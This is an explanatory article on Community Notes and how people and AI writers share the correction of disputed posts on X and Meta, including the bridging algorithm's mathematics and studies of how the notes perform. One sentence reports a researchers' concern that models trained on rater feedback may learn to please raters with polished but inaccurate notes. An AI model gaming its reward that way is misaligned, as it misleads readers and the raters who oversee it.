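# Hybrid human and AI adjudication of disputed claims on large platforms

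## What is hybrid adjudication of disputed claims?

In hybrid adjudication, people and AI models share the work of deciding which corrections a social media platform shows beside disputed posts. Large platforms carry far more doubtful claims than paid fact-checkers can examine. Several now rely on volunteers, who write short sourced corrections, or notes, and vote on which ones the public should see. The best-documented system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. X has let AI accounts propose notes since September 2025. According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by June 2026 a single automated writer run by X's own Community Notes team produced 52% of the notes shown publicly, though people still voted on each one.

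### One post and its correction

On 18 October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC aired aerial footage of a huge crowd on Boston Common, at one of that day's many "No Kings" rallies against President Trump. Clips spread on X, and an automated account with the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on one of them that dated the video to a 2017 protest in Boston. C.J. Robinson identified the account in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), written for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), and reported that the note was wrong and that X's system never approved it.

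Any system for correcting posts has to choose a post, research it, draft a correction, judge the correction, display it, and revise or withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. The Boston clip went through most of these six stages several times, handled by different parties.

Adjudication begins with choosing which claims to check. AI accounts on X pick from feeds of candidate posts, which X compiles from users' requests for a note and other signs of doubt, such as replies asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Professional fact-checkers choose claims themselves. For example, PolitiFact's *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* (Jacobson and Tuquero, 2025) examined Senator Ted Cruz's accusation that Democrats were passing off old video as new.

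The professionals' research was slow and fairly manual. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's verification unit, ran reverse image searches on several frames and found no copy older than the rally. In *Fact Check*, written for the site Lead Stories, Thompson (2025) compared landmarks and found that the 2017 crowd had stood in a different part of the Common. She also wrote to MSNBC, which confirmed the date. Jacobson and Tuquero used a television monitoring service to place the broadcast at about 11:35 a.m. on the day of the rally. Outsiders cannot tell what research the AI account did, because X does not see how developers build their bots. Its draft included three links, but BBC Verify found that none supported the claim about the footage.

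Drafting on X means condensing the result to fit the 280-character limit, with a link to a source. PolitiFact published a full article with a verdict of "False" two days after the rally.

The volunteers did not approve the draft at the judging stage, so X never showed it to the general public. But contributors could see it under the label "Not shown on X. Needs ratings", and screenshots spread widely. CJR traced Cruz's post to those screenshots. Grok repeatedly gave users the same false date, apparently drawing on the unapproved draft. Cruz's post later disappeared, Grok changed its answer and began citing BBC Verify, and the AI account acknowledged its error. Although the rating stage worked, the false date reached a large audience because X has to show a draft to many contributors to collect their ratings.

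### Who does what

The main designs assign the six stages differently.

| Stage | Professional fact-check | Crowd notes | Chatbot answer | AI note writer | Collaborative note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the post | Journalists | Contributors, often after users' requests | The user who asks | A model, from feeds of users' requests | A contributor who requests a note |
| Research | Journalists | Contributor | Model | Model | Model, with contributors' suggestions |
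| Draft | Journalists | Contributor | Model | Model | Model |
| Judge | Journalists | Raters | Nobody before display | Raters, sometimes after a model's screening | Raters, after automated checks |
| Display | Publisher | Platform, once raters agree | Platform, at once | Platform, once raters agree | Platform, once raters agree |
| Revise or withdraw | Journalists | Raters, by changing their verdict; the writer, by deleting | Model, if someone challenges it | Raters; the account's operator, by deleting or replacing | Model, in response to ratings and suggestions |

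A chatbot's answer is the fastest of these because it reaches the reader without review. The lack of review also let Grok repeat the Boston error to one user after another.

In the hybrids, people still decide what the public sees, but models do some of the judging too, by filtering much of what people get to vote on. The Community Writer, the automated account behind that 52%, uses other models to screen its drafts before any contributor sees them. In June 2026 it submitted a note on fewer than a third of the posts for which it had drafted one. Another model monitors early ratings and can withdraw a note after as few as three if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail.

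Models can also merge several proposed notes on one post into a single note, as Supernotes, an experimental system from 2025, does. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) places such merging at one end of a spectrum of human involvement and fully automated fact-checking at the other. The paper studies collaborative notes, which fall between the two. A model drafts each note and rewrites it as contributors rate it and suggest changes. A model might instead assist the judges, for example by arguing for and against a note before they vote.

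### Notes, contributors and statuses

A contributor is a user who has enrolled to write or rate notes, and is called a rater when rating. Platforms set some requirements for contributors. From 2022, Twitter let new contributors write notes only after they had earned a score of five for rating other people's notes well. Under Meta's *Community Notes* rules, contributors must be adults with accounts more than six months old, and their ratings don't count until they have made ten.

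On X a rater marks a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can attach a reason such as incorrect information or argumentative language. A bridging algorithm then looks for notes that win approval from raters who usually disagree with each other, so a simple majority is not enough. The result is one of three statuses:

- **Currently Rated Helpful**: the note appears under the post for everyone. A note effectively needs ten ratings to get here.
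- **Currently Rated Not Helpful**: raters have rejected the note. Five ratings can suffice.
- **Needs More Ratings**: there is no consensus yet, and only contributors see the note. Most notes stay here.

"Currently" means that later ratings can still change a note's status. Meta locks a published note's status after two weeks, and X locks a collaborative note's status once the note has gone two weeks without a change.

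Formally, the platform takes no part in the verdict. X states that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. Someone who objects to a note on their post can ask for an additional review. On Meta's platforms, different contributors do that review, and the note stays up in the meantime.

Raters can rate an accurate note as unhelpful because it misses the point of the post or lectures the reader, and they can rate a mistaken note as helpful because it reads well.

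### Two errors, and capture

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways such a system can fail. Suppression is the share of helpful notes that go unpublished, and pollution is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. Suppose contributors propose 100 notes, of which 40 are helpful, and the platform publishes 20, of which 18 are helpful. Suppression is then 55%, because 22 of the 40 helpful notes go unpublished, and pollution is 10%, because 2 of the 20 published notes are unhelpful. A platform can push pollution towards zero by publishing almost nothing, but suppression then approaches 100%.

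Truong and colleagues could compute both rates exactly because they simulated the notes and knew each one's true quality. On a live platform, nobody knows this for every note, so researchers have to estimate the rates, for example by asking experts to check samples.

One example of pollution is a note from October 2023, early in the Gaza war, that appeared under a Hamas video Donald Trump Jr. had shared. The note wrongly described recent footage as a year old, and a corrected note later replaced it. The Boston draft contained much the same mistake but counts towards neither error, because it was a bad note that stayed unpublished. Neither rate measures any harm a draft does while it waits for ratings.

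CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) documents a likely case of note suppression. An account named Shadow of Ezra posted that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code word for methamphetamine. A note rebutting this gained Helpful status in about three hours. The account's operator then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had returned to Needs More Ratings status and was no longer publicly visible. The timing does not prove that the subscribers' votes caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other.

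Those appeals were attempts at capture, meaning control of the outcome by a party with an interest in it, through the raters. Someone who operates an AI writer could also flood the system with notes that favour one side, and the developer of the underlying model could bias every draft it produces. The platform could also attempt capture. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on the system at X, reply in effect that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and faces the same rules as any other AI account. This addresses the suspicion of privileged access but does less to address scale, because one team's choices of model and training data now shape about half of what readers see. Neither source offers evidence that X has used this position to favour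 a side.

### From Birdwatch to collaborative notes

Twitter launched Birdwatch in January 2021 as a pilot with about 1,000 contributors and renamed it Community Notes in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. For several years the system relied entirely on people, while other platforms paid for professional fact-checking.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and on 13 March it launched a pilot of Community Notes there. For *A first look at Meta's Community Notes*, Mantzarlis (2025) asked three participants for screenshots over four days and collected 61 posts. Some of the notes were inaccurate, and he suspected that AI had written some of them. The sample was tiny, as he acknowledged, but it suggests that a nominally all-human system may already contain AI-written text. By September 2026 Meta had begun testing in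 16 Latin American countries, where people could enrol but no notes appeared yet. TikTok introduced a similar feature, Footnotes, and reported more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. YouTube also began testing notes on videos.

X opened the writing stage to AI on 1 July 2025 with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", as The Week (2025) reported. It admitted the first AI writer on 2 September. That autumn, CJR counted eight AI writers, which together wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By the following June, the Community Writer alone wrote more than half.

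Collaborative notes followed on 5 February 2026. When a contributor requests a note, Grok now writes a draft, which others rate and try to improve. At first, only contributors with "top writer" status could start one, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). By 5 May, the feature had produced 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts. X has also been working on the display stage. In July, Musk promised direct messages to users about posts that receive a note, according to Campbell's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

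### Anyone may write, only people rate

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind X's arrangement. It proposes that people and language models submit notes to a single pool, and that only people rate the notes.

They describe professional fact-checking as slow, small in scale and distrusted by large parts of the public. Community Notes avoids this distrust but depends on volunteers to research claims, reconcile sources and draft neutral summaries. Language models show promise at these tasks. They argue that handing the tasks to models need not make the system less legitimate, because trust comes "not from who drafts the notes, but from who evaluates them". Readers accept a note because people who usually disagree have approved it.

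Human writers remain part of the design. Li and colleagues expect them to do better on breaking news and niche subjects, and to notice topics that the automated writers overlook. The ratings also serve as training data. In a method the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback, a model learns to write notes using the predicted ratings of a varied community as its reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge risks, the main one being that models may learn to please raters with polished but inaccurate notes.

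The paper's case depends mostly on the claim about trust, which it supports with argument but does not test. Three of its nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found in 2024 that notes addressing the particular post raise trust in fact-checks more than generic misinformation flags do, which is some evidence that the text itself matters to readers. If part of the trust comes from the explanation, it matters who drafts it.

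Raters can also only accept or reject the notes submitted to them. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had notes from AI writers only. Miller and colleagues read this as a sign that contributors saw the AI note, found it good enough and felt no need to write another. Some may not have had the time. Either way, raters had no human-written note to compare it with on those posts.

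## How does a bridging algorithm decide which notes are shown?

Contributors rate each note, and the platform uses a rule to decide from those ratings whether to show it. Birdwatch's first rule required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Outside researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could exploit such a rule. A large group of honest raters can also approve a misleading note because it fits what they already believe. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement they built at Twitter. It estimates how much of a note's approval comes from generous raters and from raters who share the note's point of view, and scores the note on the remaining approval.

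Meta explains the idea with three sports fans. Alex and Harshita have each rated the same five football notes helpful, while Maria rated all five not helpful. Now all three rate a new note about the football championship helpful. Alex and Harshita's agreement was predictable from their past ratings, so Maria's rating is the informative one.

### The model

The algorithm records a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n* as a sum of four parts:

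> predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the same for every rating and reflects how readily raters in general choose "helpful".
- iᵤ belongs to the rater. Lenient raters have high values and harsh ones low values.
- fᵤ × fₙ captures the match between viewpoints. fᵤ is the rater factor, and fₙ is the corresponding number for the note. If the two have the same sign, the prediction goes up, and if their signs differ, it goes down. A note with a factor of zero appeals equally to both ends.
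- iₙ belongs to the note and is its helpfulness score. It covers the approval that the other parts leave unexplained.

Community Notes uses a technique called matrix factorization. The ratings form a table with a row for every rater, a column for every note and almost every cell empty. The method gives each row and column a couple of numbers, chosen so that combining them reproduces the filled cells as closely as possible. Recommender systems use it to guess which films a particular viewer will like, whereas Community Notes uses it to remove the part of the prediction that is personal to each rater. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X now refits about nine million of these numbers every hour, for some three million notes and 1.5 million raters.

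The algorithm calculates rater factors entirely from past ratings, without being given anyone's politics, and people who tend to approve the same notes end up with similar values. The sign of the factors is arbitrary, because multiplying every factor by −1 leaves the predictions unchanged, as *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out. To learn what the axis means, researchers have to compare it with outside information. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) did this for 13 countries, using 135 million ratings and separate estimates of people's ideology, and found that the algorithm picks up the main polarising divide in each.

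### Fitting the numbers

The algorithm looks for the values that make the following total as small as possible, summed over all the ratings, raters and notes:

> (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The squared error rewards accurate predictions. The other terms are penalties that pull every number towards zero unless the ratings justify a different value. The model needs these penalties because it has little data on most notes and raters. In the first 45 weeks of Birdwatch, the median note had four ratings and the median rater had rated eight notes.

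The penalty on the helpfulness score is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, and this difference produces most of the bridging. When shared viewpoint and real helpfulness could both explain a note's approval, the viewpoint explanation incurs a smaller penalty, so the fit attributes as much of the approval as possible to viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance on purpose because they worried more about showing bad notes than about missing good ones.

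As a side effect, the penalties keep the factor of a rater with little history close to zero, so the rater looks neutral. Goyal and colleagues consider this a weakness because the model cannot attribute a neutral rater's approval to viewpoint, so that approval counts for more.

The model also uses only one dimension to represent disagreement. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second, the typical prediction error on ratings they had held back fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, and the results became harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add dimensions as the programme grew. Goyal and colleagues defend using a single dimension by analogy with the US Congress, where one dimension accounts for over 83% of the variation in recorded votes.

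### The publication test

In 2022, a note earned Helpful status if its helpfulness score was at least 0.40, and "Currently Rated Not Helpful" status if its score was −0.08 or less. Notes in between stayed at "Needs More Ratings". After a first run, the algorithm dropped raters whose early votes matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts, as well as raters whose own notes had done badly. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings, and a second run on the remainder produced the final scores.

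X's main scorer, Core, still requires a note to score at least 0.40 and to have a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes with a strong slant however well they score. Among other conditions, a note also needs a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Truong and colleagues, who worked from the release notes to X's open-source code, describe a filter on unreliable raters in the current version. X waits briefly before showing the public a note that meets every condition, and locks the note's status two weeks after it was written.

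### Thirty approvals, three scores

Suppose three notes each receive 30 ratings, all "helpful". Every rater has the same baseline (μ + iᵤ) of 0.4, so each rating leaves 0.6 to explain. Raters on one side have a factor of +0.5 and those on the other −0.5. Holding the raters' numbers fixed, and using Laprevotte's estimate of how strongly the penalties act on a single note today, the best fit gives these results:

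| Approvals from each side | Share helpful | Note factor | Helpfulness score | Majority vote | Core's two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 0 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.24 | Show | Fail |
| 25 and 5 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.41 | Show | Pass, barely |
| 15 and 15 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.46 | Show | Pass |

A vote count cannot distinguish these notes, but the model can. It can attribute most of the one-sided note's approval to shared viewpoint by giving the note a factor that matches its raters. This doesn't work for the evenly supported note, because any factor that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other by the same amount. The model therefore has to attribute that note's approval to its helpfulness score.

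Bridging does not require equal support from both sides, but a few raters from the less represented side can decide whether a note is shown. In the middle row, five approvals from across the divide are enough. If those five had rated the note unhelpful instead, its score would have dropped to about 0.14, even though 25 of the 30 raters still approved of it.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether matrix factorization selects better notes than the supermajority rule did. In December 2021 they showed Twitter users potentially misleading tweets, with or without a note, and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. Notes chosen by supermajority made people 22% less likely to agree, the same as the average for all the notes tested. Notes chosen by matrix factorization made them 41% less likely to agree. Respondents also found these notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about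 three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

The 41% reduction is probably an overestimate, because the team used the same survey to choose the algorithm from several candidates. In a new survey the following April, with 15,935 respondents and 46 different notes, the reduction was 26%. That survey also included notes that scored somewhat below the publication threshold, which may explain part of the difference.

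### Why well-liked notes stay hidden

The penalty on the helpfulness score also makes the algorithm wait. Take each rating of a note and subtract what the rater's generosity and viewpoint would predict. The average of these leftovers, or residuals, shows how much raters like the note for its own sake. But the helpfulness score is smaller than this average, and Laprevotte shows by how much. For a note with *k* ratings:

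> helpfulness score = mean residual × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

It is as if every note started life with about nine imaginary ratings, each with a residual of zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With few real ratings the imaginary ones dominate, and with hundreds they hardly matter. Rearranged, the 0.40 threshold becomes a requirement on the mean residual:

> mean residual ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 ÷ k)

A note with 10 ratings therefore needs a mean residual of about 0.76, one with 20 needs 0.58, and one with 50 needs 0.47. A note with five ratings would need 1.12, which it cannot reach unless the raters' baselines are below zero. This fits the effective minimum of ten ratings. The evenly supported note in the table, with unanimous approval and a mean residual of 0.6, would not have passed until its eighteenth rating.

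Some caution of this kind is sensible, because three enthusiastic ratings might come from luck or from three friends, and shrinkage protects against both. But many notes never get the further ratings they need. Laprevotte rebuilt Core and looked at 529,847 pending notes that met all its main conditions except the 0.40 score. About a third of them, 178,783 notes, had a mean residual above 0.40 and were held back only because they had too few ratings. They would pass if enough further ratings resembled those they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 69% received no further ratings from established raters after their first three days. Miller and colleagues likewise found that 54% of pending notes on X had fewer than ten ratings. For a large share of notes, then, "Needs More Ratings" is in practice the final status, and it has more to do with how few people rated the note than with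 what they thought of it.

### How support can lower a score

Under this algorithm, even a favourable rating can lower a note's score. For example, a note with 50 ratings and a mean residual of 0.475 scores 23.75 ÷ 58.97, or 0.403, just enough for publication. Then one more rater, whose usual rating would be 0.4, calls the note "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5. The residual is +0.1, so this person likes the note slightly more than expected. But the score falls to 23.85 ÷ 59.97, or 0.398, and the note no longer qualifies.

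The score is a kind of average, so any residual below 0.40 pulls down a note near the threshold. Even a full "helpful" rating lowers the score if it comes from a generous rater with a baseline of 0.7, because the residual is only 0.3.

A rater's viewpoint can also cause a helpful rating to lower a note's helpfulness score. Suppose moderates on one side have given a note lukewarm support, and someone much further out on that side then rates it helpful. Approval now seems to rise with distance from the centre, so the refitted model attributes more of the earlier support to viewpoint as well, and the score can fall.

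These effects are small for any single vote, and a note close to the threshold may well cross back later. But the effects make the system harder to explain to the volunteers who run it. A contributor who gives a note mild support sometimes helps to hide it, and cannot tell this from the rating form.

### Attempts to publish more and sooner

X has responded by adding a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which went into production on 10 November 2025. According to Laprevotte, it can publish notes with fewer ratings after Core has evaluated them. A note that fails Core's test may therefore still appear.

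Goyal and colleagues would change how much each rater counts. Core drops raters it considers unreliable, but gives all the others equal weight once it has allowed for generosity and viewpoint. Their model multiplies the note's quality by a number for each rater, ρ, which measures how closely that person's past ratings have followed the quality of notes:

> predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

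A rater with ρ = 1 has the same influence as before. If someone votes at random or purely on party lines, their ρ moves towards zero. Giving more weight to predictable raters instead turned out to reward the wrong people, because committed partisans are the easiest to predict.

The researchers fitted the model to 45 million ratings of notes on political posts from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Raters' weights differed modestly: the bottom 1% had less than half the normal influence, and the top 1% had about 1.5 times the normal influence. Still, the differences seem to reflect a real trait of the raters. Estimates from two halves of each rater's history correlated at 0.41 overall and at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. On widely rated notes, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy.

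"Accuracy" here means how closely a model's early estimates matched its own later ones, because there is no agreed list of good and bad notes. The researchers acknowledge that a model that settled quickly on wrong answers would do well on this test, so they also generated artificial ratings for notes of known quality. With 30% of raters behaving badly, the weighted model's error was about a quarter lower than the standard model's. But the artificial ratings followed the weighted model's own assumptions, and the standard model in both tests used equal penalties, without the heavier one that X puts on the helpfulness score. The 26% to 40% saving may therefore not carry over to X's system.

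Laprevotte leaves the rater numbers alone and replaces the threshold. The proposed rule publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence behind notes that X has already published. For the raters on each side of the divide, the rule tracks four quantities:

- the total weight of support for the note
- the total weight of opposition
- the number of ratings
- the number of ratings from people far from the centre

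Each note therefore has eight numbers. A new note beats an old one if it does at least as well on all eight, where more opposition counts as doing worse. To be published, a new note must beat at least five earlier notes that reached Helpful status, which serve as its precedents. It also must not be beaten by any note that X rated unhelpful, and it needs a minimum amount of support, equivalent to about eight typical ratings. Subject matter doesn't affect the comparison, so a note about vaccines can serve as a precedent for one about football.

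The last requirement is an opposition margin. Before publishing a note, the rule checks that it would still qualify if one hostile rating of the maximum weight were added on either side, so a single real opponent cannot disqualify a note that has just passed. Because the rule adds up support instead of averaging it, a favourable rating can never count against a note, at least until someone recalculates the raters' numbers.

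Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public records in order, covering 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule recovered 75.4% of the notes X had published and added 35,945 that X had not. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier, after allowing for X's processing delays. X later rated only 31 of the added notes unhelpful.

As a less partisan check on quality, Laprevotte used the ratings X collects by occasionally showing people randomly chosen notes. These raters approved of the added notes 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published, a difference within the margin of error. Approval for all of X's published notes was higher, at 90.8%. Lowering Core's threshold until it added a similar number of notes gave worse results. A loosened copy of the Gaussian scorer was more competitive, and the notes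 only it added had slightly higher approval than those only the precedent rule added. X may therefore already be using much of the remedy.

The results depend heavily on the margin. Without it, the rule adds 139,019 notes and approval falls to 82.7%. With two imaginary opponents instead of one, the rule adds only 8,588 notes and becomes slower than X.

Even with unlimited data, a replay cannot show how people would have rated a note once it was shown to everyone, because showing it changes who rates it and how. About a third of the notes that the rule added before their status locked no longer met its conditions when it did lock, which hints at this problem. Rechecking them until then would leave 22,351 additions with 91.0% approval, so much of the benefit would remain, though with fewer notes. The rule also treats X's past decisions as its standard, so it will repeat any consistent mistake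 in them.

### Agreement and truth

The helpfulness score measures how much more raters approve of a note than their generosity and their position on one learned axis would predict. The algorithm never opens a source or checks a claim against the facts. Any checking is left to the raters, and some of them don't do it.

Even so, agreement between raters who usually disagree is evidence that a note is accurate. The classical argument is Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. Among 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Partisan raters' errors are not independent. Thirty people on the same side may all approve a false note for the same reason, and their votes then provide little more evidence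 than one vote. Shared partisanship is a less likely explanation when the people who approve a note usually disagree. If someone inclined to reject a note accepts it anyway, the sources may well have persuaded them.

In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes. Under these ideal conditions, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. When raters were still honest but ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes in every version they tried. When the notes were highly polarised, close to 80% of published notes were unhelpful. The algorithm's inference therefore depends on plenty of ratings and on notes that are not too partisan, and the second condition is hardest to meet in political disputes.

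Bridging also corrects for only one source of shared error. Raters on the left and right can hold the same misconception, or trust the same respectable-looking link without opening it. The note that misdated footage from the Gaza war received enough approval to be shown publicly. A note may also appeal to both political sides but divide people by nationality or some other trait that a single axis does not represent.

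The design can also keep a true note from being shown because raters don't agree on it. If an accurate correction angers one side, the model attributes its ratings to viewpoint and the helpfulness score stays low, as has happened to real corrections. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes systematically under-moderates polarising content, with particular risks around elections. The correction is still true, but withholding it could be defended as restraint on grounds of persuasion and legitimacy, since a correction that half the audience rejects may persuade few of the people it is meant for.

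Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and accuracy is only one part of helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues call a note "objectively informative" if it improves readers' understanding of a tweet's main claim, but they measured whether readers became less likely to agree with the claim, a test that a persuasive but wrong note would also have passed.

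## How well do people do without AI?

Figures for human performance depend on when researchers collected them. People submitted all the notes on X before September 2025, so earlier figures describe a crowd working without AI accounts, while later ones combine people and AI accounts. Meta's programme is still closer to X's original human-only system. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, reports in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) that Meta does not plan to let AI accounts submit notes, though contributors may use AI to help write their own.

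### Are published notes accurate?

The best-known accuracy figure comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA. Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues checked a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines that X had shown publicly, and found about 97% of them accurate. That implies pollution of about 3%, which is impressive for volunteers working on such a politicised subject. The study could not measure suppression because it looked only at notes that had already passed the vote.

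Vaccines are also an unusually well-documented subject. In 2022 and 2023, the period studied, contributors could link to published trials and safety data, and raters could check them. The Boston crowd footage had no comparable sources in its first hours, so someone had to compare landmarks or write to the broadcaster. An audit of notes on breaking news could produce quite different results.

Truong and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of ordinary people judged claims almost as accurately as professional fact-checkers. The researchers chose which claims those groups judged, whereas contributors on a platform choose for themselves. The Oversight Board cites studies showing that contributors on X in the United States tend to write notes on the other party's posts and to approve notes by people on their own side.

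A Community Note can be accurate and still add little. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the US midterm elections of 3 November. Many offered unnecessary context or an opinion instead of checking a fact.

### How many notes reach readers?

Most notes never appear in public. The exact share depends on the period and on what researchers count.

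| Share | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | Notes on X that reached Helpful status | January 2021 to January 2025 |
| 9% | The same, from a separate count of 1.5 million notes | January 2021 to January 2025 |
| 13.55% | Posts on X with at least one proposed note that received a Helpful one | January 2021 to January 2025 |
| 13.1%, falling to 8.2% | Notes on X, leaving out those arguing that no note was needed | March 2024 and May 2025 |
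| About 6% | Notes written on Meta's platforms | March to September 2025 |

The first and third figures come from a study by Mohammadi and colleagues that Truong and colleagues cite. The second follows from counts in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025), which found 135,000 Helpful notes in X's public files. Raters had rejected only 51,000, and the other 1.3 million had no verdict, often because too few people had rated them.

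Some of those 1.3 million notes deserved to stay hidden, so the publication rate alone doesn't measure suppression. A 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, provides a better measure. Among the misleading X posts it examined for which someone had proposed an accurate note, 74% never displayed the note. Later papers often quote this as a figure for misleading posts in general, but the report was about election disinformation, where agreement is especially hard to reach. The group also judged for itself which notes were accurate.

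Meta's 6% publication rate comes from a 10 September 2025 post by Guy Rosen, a Meta executive, reproduced in Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. Rosen wrote that more than 70,000 contributors had written more than 15,000 notes, "6% published". That is roughly 900 published notes in the programme's first six months. The Oversight Board repeated the 6% figure in its March 2026 opinion. Meta had also given the Board the numbers of notes written and published and the average time to consensus, but in confidence, so the opinion contains no newer rate.

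The programme has grown since then. In September 2026 Meta announced that it had more than 1.4 million contributors, who had produced more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, takes the 50,000 to be published notes. That is plausible, since a Meta spokesperson told Mantzarlis that an average of 240 notes now appear each day, which would add up to 50,000 in about seven months. But Meta has not said how many notes people wrote over the same period, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 6% still holds.

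Meta told the Board that it would publish data comparable to X's, including the text and ratings of unpublished notes. In November 2026 its public page still linked to only about 40 helpful notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis got his much larger collection from a data feed behind that page.

### Do notes slow the spread of a post?

Once a note appears on a post, the post spreads substantially less. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), tracked about 40,000 posts on X. They estimated what would have happened to each post without its note by combining the histories of similar posts that had none. On average, posts received 46% fewer reposts after the note appeared than this comparison predicted. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62%, or 61%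 in an earlier version of their paper.

These percentages cover only the reposts made after a note appears. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts over a post's whole lifetime by only 11% to 12%. If a note prevents nearly half of the reposts that would have followed it, but only about an eighth of the total, then roughly three-quarters of reposts happen before it appears. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows that a note's effect depends heavily on how soon it appears.

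Estimates of how long a note takes to reach the required agreement vary widely. Borenstein and colleagues cite an average of 15.5 hours, and Truong and colleagues cite 26 hours. The Oversight Board cites a third study with an average of 65.7 hours, but that figure starts from the original post and so includes the time before anyone wrote a note. A few very late notes can also raise an average. On any of these figures, most notes don't appear in the first hours, when a viral post gets much of its audience.

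The delay probably explains an apparent contradiction in Chuai and colleagues' work. In another study, they found that introducing Community Notes had no measurable effect on engagement with misinformation on X. That study measured the programme's effect on overall engagement, including engagement with posts whose notes came late, while the 62% applies to posts that displayed a note. Because notes appear on only a small share of misleading posts, and appear late, even a strong effect on those posts can easily be too small to detect in the total.

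Notes also affect the people who post and reply. Studies that Borenstein and colleagues review found that users were more likely to delete a post after it received a note, and deleted it sooner. Replies to posts with notes became angrier, and one study found that the users who wrote the posts gained followers and likes.

Many widely seen posts get no note. During the riots that followed the Southport stabbings in Britain in 2024, five prominent accounts that spread false information collected over 430 million views. According to research cited by the Oversight Board, only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a note. Not all of those posts were necessarily false, so the figure may overstate how much false information went without a note, but the volunteers clearly had little effect on what most people saw.

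### A shrinking pool of writers

The system also depends on people continuing to write notes that will probably never appear. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, described a study of X's contributors by Zahra Arjmandi-Lari, Alexios Mantzarlis and Tom Stafford. More than 280,000 people had written at least one note, but only 30,000 to 40,000 did so each month in 2024. The most active 1% wrote almost a third of that year's helpful notes. Among people who began writing in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who began in the second half of 2024.

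The researchers suspected that people give up because their notes stay hidden. To test this, they compared contributors whose first note scored just above the 0.40 publication threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. The two groups' notes were about equally good, so any later difference should come from publication itself. Contributors whose first note was published were 5% more likely to write another.

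That effect is too small to explain most of the decline. The share of notes that X published fell by only about five percentage points between March 2024 and May 2025, so only a few contributors lost the encouragement of seeing their notes published. Most people must be leaving for other reasons, perhaps because the novelty has worn off or because it's easy to ask Grok instead.

### How do professional fact-checkers compare?

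Professional fact-checkers aren't reliably faster at the first check. PolitiFact's article on the Boston footage took two days, longer than most of the average delays above. On Meta's platforms, fact-checkers gain their advantage after the first check, when Meta's software looks for copies of the debunked claim and labels them immediately.

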